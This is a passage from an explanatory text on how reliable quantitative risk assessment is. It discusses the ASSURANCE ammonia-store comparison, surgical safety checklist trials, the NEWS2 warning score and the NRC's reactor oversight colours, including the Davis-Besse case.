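An estimate close to a tolerance limit has to be especially accurate. In Rae and colleagues' example, an aircraft system may have at most one dangerous fault per million flight hours, and analysts estimate 0.8. An error of more than 0.2 could let an unsafe system pass.

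Nobody can check a plant's total risk estimate against the true risk, but several teams can assess the same plant. If their estimates differ widely, most of them must be wrong.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The European ASSURANCE project carried out this test between 1998 and 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from six countries assessed a real ammonia store. The store had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams included consultants, research institutes, a university and the UK's safety regulator. All the teams had the same documents, made one visit together and shared the answers to their questions.

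Six teams estimated how often each of eleven accidents would happen, and their answers differed enormously. The coordinators then gave all the teams the same values for some inputs, such as the length of each pipe and the number of deliveries a year, and the teams recalculated.

| What breaks | Lowest and highest estimates per year | Highest divided by lowest | The same ratio with common inputs |
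|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to the arm that unloads trucks | 1 in 6.7 million to 1 in 270 | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A 10-inch pipe | 1 in 50 million to 1 in 2,500 | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 1 in 29 million to 1 in 4,300 | 6,800 | 44 |
| Connection to the arm that unloads ships | 1 in 240,000 to 1 in 170 | 1,400 | 615 |
| The tank on a truck | 1 in 670 million to 1 in 4.3 million | 150 | 3,100 |

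Some of the disagreement in the first round had almost trivial causes. One team counted 10 metres of the 10-inch pipe, while others counted 900. Teams also consulted different databases, or took different numbers from the same one. They would have avoided some of this with more help from the plant's staff, so the results with common inputs are a fairer measure of the method. Most of those results still differed by a factor of between 10 and 100.

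In the truck connection case, one team split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Databases covered only the first cause, so the team had to guess the rest, and those guesses made up most of its total. Without that team, the highest estimate would be 40 times the lowest instead of 14,000 times. Lauridsen and colleagues call its figure exceptionally pessimistic. But nobody knows the true rate, and the other teams may be the ones that were wrong, because they left out causes that had no data.

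Shared inputs do not always bring teams' estimates closer together. For the tank on a truck, the spread grew because one team's second estimate was more than 600 times its first.

These differences would matter to the plant's neighbours, because Dutch planners set limits using the yearly risk of death for someone who stays at a given place all the time. The teams estimated the average radius of the zone where that risk exceeds 1 in 100,000 at anywhere from 125 to 1,310 metres. The largest zone would cover over a hundred times as much land as the smallest.

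On another question, even a hundredfold disagreement made no difference. The teams were asked, in effect, how many people might die in an accident with a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, and answered anywhere from 20 to 2,000. The Dutch criterion allowed 10, so every team that did the calculation found the risk too high. (The coordinators had invented a dense local population, so this isn't a verdict on the real plant.)

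Rae and colleagues take ASSURANCE and similar exercises as strong evidence against the claim that quantitative risk assessment is accurate, and they found no study that contradicted these exercises. The evidence is old and comes from chemical plants, so it can't be used to determine the size of the error in every industry. But it does mean that anyone who wants to use an estimate of 0.8 to show that a system meets a limit of 1 has the burden of proving that the estimate is accurate enough.

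Rae and colleagues are a little less critical of the other two claims. They call the claim that the numbers are worth their cost unsupported, because nobody has run a controlled comparison to test it. They think it plausible that assessments do some good, and believe that good ones probably help people design safer systems. But they think the practice would be hard to defend if "some good" were all that anyone could show, because assessments are expensive.

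### Telling a good assessment from a bad one

Defenders of quantitative risk assessment often reply that the problems critics have found lie in particular assessments rather than in the method. That reply helps a regulator only if the regulator can tell good assessments from bad ones before an accident happens. Rae and colleagues therefore collected 78 flaws from published criticism, peer reviews and their own experience, and sorted them into levels of maturity. An assessment reaches a level only if it has none of the flaws listed at the levels below.

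| Level | What it means | Examples of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrepeatable | Readers can't reconstruct what the analysts did | No sources, no stated scope |
| 2. Invalid | The flaws cause far more uncertainty than the subject itself | Ignoring human error, using an outdated design, making claims the analysis doesn't support |
| 3. Valid but inaccurate | The flaws cause about as much uncertainty as the subject itself | Treating linked failures as independent, ignoring doubts about the model |
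| 4. Accurate but challengeable | Competent people disagree and current science can't settle it | Disputed choices of data |

No real assessment can reach the ideal level above these. Level 2 has the most flaws, 36 of the 78, and many of them are omissions. In the Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, the assessment did not match the world. The plant's designers allowed for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. Modelling suggested that 15.7 metres was credible, and a wave of about 14 metres caused the accident.

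The levels are most useful as a checklist for reviewers. Rae and colleagues assigned flaws to levels by judgement and describe the scheme as a hypothesis that needs testing. Some placements are debatable, such as putting false independence at level 3, where flaws are unlikely to dominate the result, when it plainly dominated in the case of the twelve bolts. A reviewer would still catch that error at level 2, which includes obviously unrealistic results.

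### When an expert's number deserves extra weight

The truck connection shows how often an assessment depends on expert judgement where data are lacking. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, ask whether experts deserve to be believed more than other people in such cases. They consider three advantages an expert might have: private information, an understanding of causes, and general skill at forecasting.

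Private information doesn't help much in estimating the risk of disasters, because so few have happened. Experts also get almost no feedback on their estimates of rare accidents, and people don't become good at a task without feedback. Rae and Alexander cite an experiment in which insurance underwriters judged the kinds of mortality risk they dealt with at work only slightly better than the public did. On questions beyond the available data, experts can be more confident than other people without being more accurate.

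Experts' most promising advantage is that they understand causes. An engineer can calculate how a loaded beam will behave or how a fire will spread, because a few well-known physical laws govern both. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing on well-understood local causes like these, but not more widely. Miller makes a similar distinction. A metallurgist can say whether a fatigue crack is plausible in a certain part, but can't say how probable it is without data.

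Superforecasters have shown that general forecasting skill exists, but Rae and Alexander think a good knowledge of current affairs may partly explain the superforecasters' success.

Asking several experts and averaging their answers usually helps. The error in the averaged answer is never larger than the experts' average error, and it is smaller when some guess too high and others too low, because their errors partly cancel. Rae and Alexander found no evidence that elaborate methods such as fuzzy algorithms or neural networks combine opinions better than simple ones.

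With rare accidents, though, even averaging the estimates involves a difficult choice between the mean and the median. For the truck connection with common inputs, the mean of the six teams' estimates is about 1 in 2,800 a year, and the median is about 1 in 390,000. The mean is so much higher because of one team's estimate. To choose between them, someone has to decide whether that team, which considered four causes, knew something the others had missed.

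### Finding weak points without trusting the total

Rae and colleagues describe a 2004 defence of quantitative risk assessment by the nuclear engineer George Apostolakis. He argued that putting numbers on risks helps people set priorities, communicate, combine knowledge from different fields, and see where they need more information. He chose not to defend the total risk estimate.

The hypothetical ammonia pipe shows how this can work. With the shared technician, a major release has a probability of about 11 in a million a year. If the plant bought valves that never stuck except through the technician's mistakes, the figure would fall only to 10. If a different technician serviced each valve, and each valve still stuck one time in a hundred, it would fall to 1. The second change is clearly better and probably cheaper. If the pipe breaks ten times as often as the analyst thinks, all these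 figures are ten times too low, but the second change is still better.

Sensitivity analysis means changing one assumption at a time to see how much the result changes. Here it would show that the owner needs to find out how often the technician makes mistakes that affect both valves. Rae and colleagues say that, in their experience, analysts rarely present this work, so the argument is stronger for what an assessment could do than for what most assessments do.

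Miller doubts that comparisons between risk estimates are more reliable than totals. If one risk is 5 ± 1 and another is 4 ± 1, the difference could be anywhere from −1 to 3, so independent errors can reverse the order. If both estimates are ten times too high, the difference is too, which would spoil a calculation of how much to spend but wouldn't change which risk is larger.

ASSURANCE offers some support for using assessments to rank risks. In the first round, four of the six teams thought the ship connection was the most likely thing to break. With common inputs, all six did, though their estimates of its likelihood still differed by a factor of 615. But the teams drew on many of the same databases, so they could have inherited the same mistakes. They also agreed less about the least likely accident in the second round than in the first.

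An owner might also find the shared technician by drawing the tree and discussing it, without any numbers. Rae and colleagues concluded in 2012 that there is no evidence that any benefits of these assessments come from the numbers rather than from the systematic search for causes. In this example, though, the owner needs at least rough numbers to see that a new rota would help more than new valves.

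### Steering the total towards a limit

Suppose the ammonia plant is allowed at most a 10-in-a-million chance of a major release each year. An analyst who assumes that 10% of valve failures are shared gets 10.8 in a million, which is over the limit. With an assumption of 9%, the result is 9.8 and the plant passes. Nobody has the data to say which assumption is right, so an analyst under pressure can choose the convenient one without lying.

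Rae and colleagues warn that estimates can drift towards the acceptable side of a target in this way. They quote the Lewis Committee, which noticed "a pervasive regulatory influence in the choice of uncertain parameters". They advise reviewers to be suspicious of results close to a limit, and treat a result that exactly meets it as a flaw.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objects to setting a numerical limit on acceptable risk at all. His *Quantitative risk assessment* explains that Anglo-Saxon law leaves courts to judge case by case whether an employer has done enough about a risk. Calling a risk acceptable means deciding that reducing it further isn't worth the money, which puts an implicit value on human life, and the people at risk can fairly ask to whom it is acceptable. Hopkins accepts that the legal approach faces the same dilemma, but he objects that a calculated answer looks more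 objective and makes the dilemma seem resolved.

In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell, like MacGillivray, would keep the analysis separate from the decision maker's preferences. This is a good rule, but a preference can still get into the analysis, as the choice between 9 and 10% shows. A stronger reply is that the 9% is written down, so a reviewer can ask where it came from, try 10%, and see the plant fail.

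This depends on someone checking the assessment. Rae and colleagues have seen reports with sources left out or calculations hidden in undocumented computer code, and note that there is limited evidence on how well expert review finds errors. Miller thinks complex models can even weaken accountability, because they give both the company and the regulator an excuse for not understanding what they have agreed to.

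Miller's larger complaint is that these models waste effort. He gave them up after ten years of building and using them. In his view, they had produced no insights, only numbers for things people already understood. He has since won approval in the UK for safety cases that contain no risk estimates. He prefers a written argument about what could go wrong and which protections are reasonable, and says this approach has revealed more options and saved money.

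To choose the strength of a control room's walls, for example, Miller would look at the pipes and activities nearby, settle on the worst leak that people can reasonably foresee, perhaps a 25-millimetre hole in the worst place, and build walls that could withstand the explosion. He wouldn't calculate how often explosions of each size will happen. This lets experts concentrate on the physics, which they are good at. The evidence that this works is Miller's own account, though, and the method still requires judging probability. Someone has to decide that a 25-millimetre hole is foreseeable and a 150-millimetre one isn't, and the walls will be too weak if that is wrong.

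### Do labels avoid these errors?

An engineer who calls a major release "very unlikely" because the pipe has two valves is assuming that the valves fail independently. The event tree contains the same assumption, but in the engineer's verbal judgement nobody can see it or vary it. A list of hazards that leaves out software faults or human error is equally incomplete whether the remaining hazards are rated by colour or by probability. Rae and colleagues say that many of the flaws they identify apply equally to assessments without numbers, and that they don't mean to promote those assessments as an alternative. Miller also criticises quantitative assessments, but he thinks they at least have some logic and rigour, and that risk matrices are unlikely to be more accurate.

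ASSURANCE allows a direct comparison because six teams estimated accident frequencies and the seventh didn't. The seventh team put each accident into one of four levels according to how many independent things had to go wrong first. It rated the ship connection among the least likely things to break, while the other six teams, given common inputs, all rated it the most likely. It also rated the tank on a truck among the most likely to rupture, whereas the other six had all initially rated it among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues blame the method, which counts barriers but ignores how strong they are. Three barriers that each fail half the time would be rated safer than one that fails one time in a hundred, even though they stop fewer accidents.

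The teams also meant different things by "likely" and "catastrophic". When they assessed a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some imagined all of the ammonia escaping at once, others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold it, and one pictured a hole in part of the roof. The disagreement was noticed because each team had to calculate how far the gas would spread, and their answers ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres.

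Leaving out probability didn't produce agreement either. French planners at the time based safety zones on how far a dangerous concentration of gas could reach, however unlikely the leak. For the rupture of a pressurised tank, the teams' estimates of the distance for the first deaths ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres.

A broad label can still be correct despite a large error in the underlying estimate, as it was in Friedman's survey of officials. If "remote" covers everything below 100 in a million a year, the ammonia pipe belongs in that category whether or not the analyst notices the shared technician. But if the category ends at 10 in a million a year, the analyst must account for the technician to label the pipe correctly.

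## Do checklists and trigger rules improve results when nobody estimates the risk?

People often fail to do what they mean to do, even when they know the dangers. By one estimate, they act on their good intentions only 53% of the time. Psychologists have studied a remedy called the if-then plan. Someone who wants to exercise more might decide, "If I get home before six on Monday, I will go for a run." Like the painted line at the hypothetical dam, the plan links a situation to a response, and nobody has to estimate a probability.

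*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of if-then plans, with more than 8,000 participants, and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one. A later meta-analysis of 642 tests found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. At the bottom of that range, the average person with a plan does better than about 61% of people without one, which is still useful for something that takes a minute and costs nothing.

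Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer point out in *Goal Implementation* that even very motivated people sometimes fail to act on their goals. The usual explanation for why plans help is that they tie the response to a cue. Someone who has already decided what to do on Monday evening doesn't have to notice the opportunity, weigh it up and find the willpower all at once.

These results may not carry over to organisations. In the experiments, the person who makes the plan usually also carries it out. At the dam, a committee might write the rule, an inspector read the gauge, and an engineer who has never met the committee lower the reservoir. The engineer may think the gauge is faulty, or worry about who will pay for the water. In the larger meta-analysis, plans worked better when people strongly wanted to reach the goal and had rehearsed what they would do. Staff following somebody else's rule for a rare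 emergency may lack both the motivation and the rehearsal.

The experiments also measure only whether people do what they had decided to do, while hospitals can test both that and whether the decision was a good one.

### Eight hospitals with a surgical checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist that surgical teams complete without calculating the patient's chance of dying. The team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. At each stop, staff confirm details aloud, such as the patient's identity, any allergies, whether the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour, and whether all the sponges and needles are accounted for. Everyone also introduces themselves by name and role.

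In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from a rural hospital in Tanzania to a university hospital in Seattle. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 patients afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications, including deaths, fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

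The researchers also checked how often teams carried out six safety measures. Teams completed every applicable measure for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards. At one of the poorer hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The overall results remained significant when the researchers left out any one hospital, including this one.

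Elsewhere the cause is less clear. One hospital in a rich country was already carrying out all six measures for 94% of patients, and that figure didn't change, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Perhaps the introductions and briefings, which the researchers couldn't measure, helped the team work better together, or perhaps something else had changed at the hospital.

Five of the six measures became significantly more common. The sixth, ensuring that a patient who might lose at least half a litre of blood had enough intravenous lines, rose only from 58% to 63%. It is the only one that depends on a forecast, because someone has to judge beforehand how much the patient will bleed. However, it applied to only 953 of the 7,688 patients, so chance could have hidden a modest improvement. The result therefore doesn't show that checklists work less well when they require a judgement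 of risk.

### A hundred hospitals with almost no change

Many health systems adopted the checklist quickly. From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. This allowed Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, to repeat the comparison on a much larger scale. For each hospital, they compared operations from two three-month periods, one ending three months before the checklist was introduced and the other starting three months after.

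| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 in eight countries | 101 in Ontario |
| Patients or procedures before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| How hospitals introduced it | A local leader, with training and visits from the researchers | Each hospital's own programme, under a public reporting rule |

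Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. No hospital had a significant change in deaths, but six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. Among children in the province, the complication rate went from 4.08% to 4.12%.

The surgeon Atul Gawande, whose team helped to develop the checklist, objects in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the Ontario study was too small to show whether the 9% fall in deaths was real. Urbach and colleagues reply that more than 200,000 procedures are plenty. The odds of dying after the checklist was introduced were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The study was therefore large enough to rule out anything like the halving of deaths that Haynes and colleagues reported, but too small to show whether deaths fell by as much as a fifth or not at all. If the measured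 fall was real, it amounted to about 60 fewer deaths in three months.

Gawande also complains that many of the operations, such as eye surgery, carry almost no risk of death. But the result was similar for patients who stayed in hospital. Their death rate was 1.71% before the checklist, close to the starting rate in the eight hospitals, and 1.58% afterwards.

### Did the hospitals use it?

The most popular explanation for the Ontario result is that surgical teams ticked the boxes without doing the steps on the checklist. Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Gawande doesn't believe such figures, and compares the Ontario study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. British hospitals also reported near-universal use after a government mandate, but observers saw teams follow the critical steps in only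 9% of cases.

He thinks that checklists need training and time. When 74 US veterans' hospitals introduced a checklist with a day of team training, deaths fell by 18% compared with other hospitals, starting only after three months. Ontario didn't require team training, though 97 of its 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some special effort.

Training doesn't guarantee better results either. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies of the WHO checklist, includes an American hospital programme with team training, monitoring and coaching. The review reports a death rate of 0.9% before the programme and 1.0% after, although infections following bowel surgery fell by half.

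Poor use of the checklist plausibly explains the Ontario results, but if every failure to reduce deaths is blamed on poor use, no result could ever show that the checklist doesn't work. Lucian Leape, a doctor who wrote an editorial about the Ontario study, told the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality that he had "a very strong bias" in favour of surgical checklists. His first thought was that something must be wrong with the study.

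Teams are most likely to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway. Comparing patients whose teams completed it with patients whose teams didn't would therefore make a useless checklist look effective. This bias could explain why, at one Dutch hospital, deaths fell only among patients with a complete checklist.

### What a comparison over time can show

Urbach and colleagues answered their critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). They think the early studies greatly overestimated the benefit. Halving deaths would be a larger effect than the checklist's parts should have combined, and larger than earlier estimates of how many surgical deaths are preventable. North American hospitals had also been carrying out many of the checklist's 19 steps for years.

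They mainly object to the design, because a study that compares a hospital with itself at an earlier date can't separate the checklist's effect from that of anything else that changed in the meantime. For example, staff might have improved because they knew researchers were watching. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room made no difference to the result, but a team can know it is in a study without seeing an observer. There were also fairly few deaths, with fewer than 60 before the checklist and just over 30 after it.

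The Ontario study has the same weakness, as its designers admit. An undetected decline in surgical results could have cancelled out a real benefit from the checklist. The designers think this is unlikely because surgical results tend to improve over time, so any trend would probably have made the checklist look better than it was.

A randomised trial can separate the checklist's effect from a general improvement at the hospital. Haynes and colleagues thought they couldn't randomise operating rooms within a hospital, because staff would carry the new habits from one room to another. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues partly avoided this difficulty in a Norwegian trial, described in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. They randomised the order in which surgical units at two hospitals started using the checklist, until every unit had it. During the rollout,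 some units were using it and others weren't, so a general improvement at the hospital would show up in both groups.

*Causal analysis of World Health Organizationʼs surgical safety checklist implementation quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019) reports that the trial found fewer complications and shorter hospital stays. This is better evidence than uncontrolled comparisons, although it comes from only two hospitals and staff knew when their unit had started using the checklist.

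Meta-analyses don't settle how large the benefit is. *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) assessed three meta-analyses of the WHO checklist. In all three, the checklist was associated with fewer complications and deaths, but the paper rated overall confidence in their results as "critically low", and most of the studies they combined were observational.

So a checklist probably reduces deaths, by much less than half in hospitals that are already fairly safe, and by more where teams have been leaving out something important such as antibiotics. A hospital manager doesn't need a more exact answer to decide whether to use one. Haynes and colleagues found the checklist cheap and quick to introduce, and under the cost-loss rule a cheap precaution against death is worth taking even if it has only a modest chance of helping. A safety measure that cost millions would need better evidence.

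The checklist also relies on numbers, even though the surgical team doesn't use any. Its designers included antibiotics within an hour of the first cut because earlier studies had found that giving antibiotics properly reduced wound infections by between 33% and 88%. The team can follow the rule without estimating the risk because researchers have already tested whether it works.

### Points for vital signs

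A checklist applies to every patient, but hospitals also need triggers that pick out the few who are getting worse. In Britain, most use NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians published in 2017. Nurses take six measurements, note whether the patient is on extra oxygen, and score each reading by how far it is from normal. A hypothetical patient with a chest infection might score as follows.

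| Measurement | Reading | Points | Readings that score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen in the blood | 95% | 1 | 91% or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 | None (extra oxygen scores 2) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 1 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse | 96 | 1 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Newly confused, or not fully awake |
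| Temperature | 38.4°C | 1 | 35.0°C or less |

The total is 6. A total of 5 or 6 requires an urgent review by a clinician competent to treat acute illness, and nurses must repeat the measurements at least every hour. A total of 7 or more requires continuous monitoring and an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. With a total of 1 to 4, a nurse decides whether the patient needs more attention. A single reading that scores 3 requires an urgent review by a ward doctor even if all the others are normal, because a low total could otherwise hide a very abnormal reading.

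None of this patient's readings is alarming alone. The score is useful because it adds up several small changes that a busy nurse might dismiss one at a time. Like the equal weights that Dawes tested, it combines measurements crudely but consistently.

The total isn't a probability. A patient with 6 points isn't twice as likely to die as one with 3, and the score doesn't give either patient's chance of dying. It also ignores age and diagnosis, so an otherwise healthy 25-year-old with flu and an 85-year-old with heart failure can both score 6, though the older patient is in much more danger.

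A hospital can work out the risk for a given total score by counting outcomes. If 4 out of every 100 patients who score 6 die or need intensive care within a day, the chance for an average patient with that score is 4%. NEWS2 builds on an earlier score whose points researchers had adjusted to fit hospital records of which patients died within 24 hours. It is therefore a good example of structure that staff use without estimating anything, though estimates helped shape its design.

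### Emergency teams in Australia

A warning is useful only if somebody responds to it. The MERIT trial (2005) tested a system for responding to warnings in 23 Australian hospitals. Some, chosen at random, introduced a medical emergency team. Staff were told to call the team whenever a patient met set criteria, such as a dangerously fast pulse or a sudden loss of consciousness, and could also call if they were seriously worried about a patient. The other hospitals carried on as before.

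The hospitals with teams made many more emergency calls, but they didn't have significantly fewer cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions combined, which was the trial's main outcome. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell during the trial across the two groups combined. A researcher who compared only the hospitals with teams before and after could easily have credited the teams with an improvement that was also happening elsewhere.

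Staff in the hospitals with teams often didn't call them when a patient met the criteria. The trial therefore tested the effect of introducing a trigger, along with training and reminders, and can't show what would have happened if staff had called every time. The effect of introducing a trigger is probably more relevant to an organisation considering one, since its own staff won't always follow it either.

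Staff may ignore a trigger partly because it is usually a false alarm. Suppose that 10 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are about to deteriorate, and that the criteria flag 8 of them along with a tenth of the other 990. Staff would make 107 calls, about one in 13 of them for a patient in real danger. The calls could still be worthwhile if each takes a doctor twenty minutes and sometimes saves a life. But a nurse who has seen twelve false alarms may hesitate to make the next call. Nobody can tell whether the calls are worthwhile without an estimate of how often they are right.

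### Would a probability do better than a score?

A hospital could replace the points with a statistical model that also uses age, diagnosis and blood tests and reports a probability, such as an 8% chance of needing intensive care within a day. In tests on past records, some machine-learned models have ranked patients better than NEWS2, while others have done no better. A model that ranks patients better can find more of those in danger with the same number of calls, or find as many with fewer false alarms.

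It is hard to judge these scores from past records, though. If a doctor notices a patient's high score and treats the infection in time, the patient never reaches intensive care, and the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Ranking patients more accurately also may not help if nurses had already noticed the extra patients the model identifies.

Nurses might not notice the difference between a risk estimate and a points score, since a rule to call the team for every patient above 5% risk is still a trigger. But whoever sets the threshold could easily move it when the hospital has more doctors or sicker patients. With a points score, they would first have to check the records to find out how much risk a total of 5 represents in that hospital.

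MERIT and the checklist studies compared a structure with ordinary care, so they can support only the weak form of the claim. The Norwegian trial does support it. Researchers could test the strong form by giving two groups of wards the same emergency team and letting them make about the same number of calls, with one group using a points score to decide when to call and the other using an estimated probability.

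NEWS2's designers could check the hospital score's points against thousands of deaths. A dam owner who adds up measurements of seepage, cracks and settlement to make a similar score might have no failures to check it against.

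## Do colour ratings and launch holds bind organisations under pressure?

Staff in the Australian hospitals often didn't call the emergency team for a patient who met the criteria, although a call takes only a few minutes. Following a rule is harder when it means closing a power station or postponing a space launch. Three American cases show how far organisations obey labels and triggers when doing so is expensive.

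| | Nuclear reactor ratings | Terrorism alert | Space shuttle launch constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What set the label | Measurements and inspection findings, compared with fixed boundaries | Officials' judgement of intelligence | A project manager's judgement of damaged seals |
| What it required | More inspections, and in the worst cases an order to the owner | Measures that each federal agency chose for itself, and advice for everyone else | A solution or a formal waiver before the next flight |
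| Who could waive it | The regulator's executive director, who must inform the commissioners | Nobody outside the federal government needed a waiver | The manager who had imposed it |
| What followed | One plant stayed green while its reactor corroded | The government abandoned the colours after nine years | Six waivers, then the loss of Challenger |

### The watch list

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear power plants in the United States. From 1986, its senior managers met twice a year to discuss plants whose safety seemed to be declining, and put some on a Watch List. Listed plants got extra inspections and a lot of bad publicity. According to the NRC's *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024), they also usually shut down for a year or two to fix their problems, which could cost $250 million to $500 million.

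The NRC had no precise criteria for putting a plant on the list. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) that the list wasn't a "consistent inventory of plants with performance problems". The NRC added the Salem plant in New Jersey only after its owner had shut it down for safety reasons. It never listed the Cooper plant in Nebraska, which shut down for safety reasons in 1994. Consultants found ten unlisted plants whose safety indicators were much like those of listed plants.

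The heads of the NRC's four regions could also veto the group's decisions, so similar plants could get different treatment. No written criterion forced managers to list a plant, so the high cost of being listed probably made them slower to do it.

An incident in 1993 shows how the lack of a trigger for shutdown can lead to delay. Workers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut tried about 30 times over 74 days to repair a steam leak without shutting down the reactor. The NRC's senior inspector at the plant recommended a shutdown, but regional managers believed they had no regulatory basis for one. The repairs eventually worsened the leak so much that the reactor had to shut down anyway. The NRC later fined the owner $237,500, less than the cost of a one-day shutdown.

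### Colours with boundaries

In April 2000 the NRC replaced these arrangements with the Reactor Oversight Process. Each plant now gets a set of colours. Some depend on performance indicators that the owner reports every quarter, such as how much cooling water leaks from the reactor system, and others on what inspectors find. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process* (2016), a brochure for the public, defines a green finding as one of very low safety significance, white as low to moderate, yellow as substantial and red as high.

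The boundaries between the upper colours are probabilities. Engineers use event trees, like the one for the ammonia plant, to calculate a reactor's core-damage frequency, which is how often they expect an accident to damage its fuel badly. A white problem increases that frequency by at most 1 in 100,000 a year, a yellow one by at most 1 in 10,000, and a red one by more. To set these boundaries for a performance indicator, analysts changed the matching input in several plants' risk models until the calculated frequency rose by those amounts. Where no risk model applied, the designers chose boundaries that would produce the response they thought a problem deserved.

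Suppose inspectors at a plant find that a backup pump couldn't have started in an emergency. According to the plant's risk model, being without the pump adds 30 in a million a year to the core-damage frequency. The finding would be yellow if the pump had been broken for a whole year, but white if it had been broken for three months, because it would then add only 7.5 in a million.

An "action matrix" then converts colours into responses. It groups the colours by "cornerstone", one of seven areas of safety such as emergency planning. The cornerstones belong to three broader areas: reactor safety, radiation safety and security.

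| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything is green | Normal inspections |
| 2 | One or two whites in a broad area | Meets the plant's managers and inspects what they have done about the problem |
| 3 | Three whites or one yellow in a cornerstone, or three whites in a broad area | Oversees the owner's assessment of itself and inspects the cause |
| 4 | One red, several yellows, or cornerstones that are repeatedly in trouble | Sends an inspection team, oversees an improvement plan and can issue an order |
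| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | Can order changes to the licence, suspend it or revoke it |

A yellow finding about the pump would put the plant in column 3, and a white one in column 2. The owner can appeal against the colour, so it has a good reason to argue that the pump broke recently. An analyst faces the same temptation when an estimate is just above a limit.

The response is much harder to waive than under the Watch List. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2021) requires a region to get approval from the agency's executive director before departing from the matrix, and the director must then inform the commissioners. But the colours alone never close a plant. A red finding leads to column 4, and officials have to judge whether performance is bad enough for column 5. The NRC reasons that reactors have several layers of protection, so one very bad finding doesn't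 necessarily make the whole plant unsafe.

Outside reviewers have mostly thought the new process better than the one it replaced. In *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, Lochbaum (2014), a critic of the NRC writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, calls it "less imperfect" than the agency's previous ratings, partly because it assesses plants every three months instead of every 18 to 24 months. The colours do separate plants, since 21 reactors were outside column 1 in January 2014. GAO (2006) also judged that oversight had improved but needed refinement, and much of the worry was about a plant in Ohio.

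### Why Davis-Besse stayed green

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes, and the acid had eaten through six inches of steel. Only a lining less than a third of an inch thick, which was not designed to hold back the pressure, kept the water in. If the lining had burst and the emergency cooling had then failed, the reactor would probably have melted down.

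GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that Davis-Besse had received only green ratings since the new process began. Lochbaum says the colours made it look like the best performer in the Midwest in the quarter when it shut down.

The NRC's leakage limit is part of the explanation. Plant owners must find and fix the source of any unexplained leakage above one gallon a minute, a limit that dates from 1973. Unexplained leakage at Davis-Besse was about 0.06 gallons a minute in the mid-1990s. After a repair in 1999, it settled at between 0.15 and 0.25, up to four times the old level but still far below the limit. The company later calculated that the crack beside the hole had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit.

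A second rule banned any leak through the reactor vessel and required a shutdown within 36 hours of finding one. That rule was strict enough, but staff could apply it only after finding the leak, and insulation covered the vessel's lid.

The plant had many other warning signs. Staff had to clean boric acid off the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though the coolers had seldom needed it before. Acid also clogged the filters on the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and the filters picked up rust. But the company came to treat the cleaning as routine maintenance. NRC inspectors knew about these signs but didn't realise what they could mean.

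The new process made the signs harder to notice. From 2000 it restricted inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance, and the reports stopped mentioning the leakage because it was below the limit. Good ratings also brought less scrutiny. The regional office had unfilled posts and was sending its inspectors to plants with worse reputations.

In hindsight, a trigger based on change, such as any lasting doubling of unexplained leakage, would have caught the problem. Daily leakage estimates are so imprecise that they sometimes come out negative, and a more sensitive rule would have caused false alarms at other plants. But an average that stays high for more than two years is not noise, and an investigation costs far less than a shutdown.

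### An estimate above the limit

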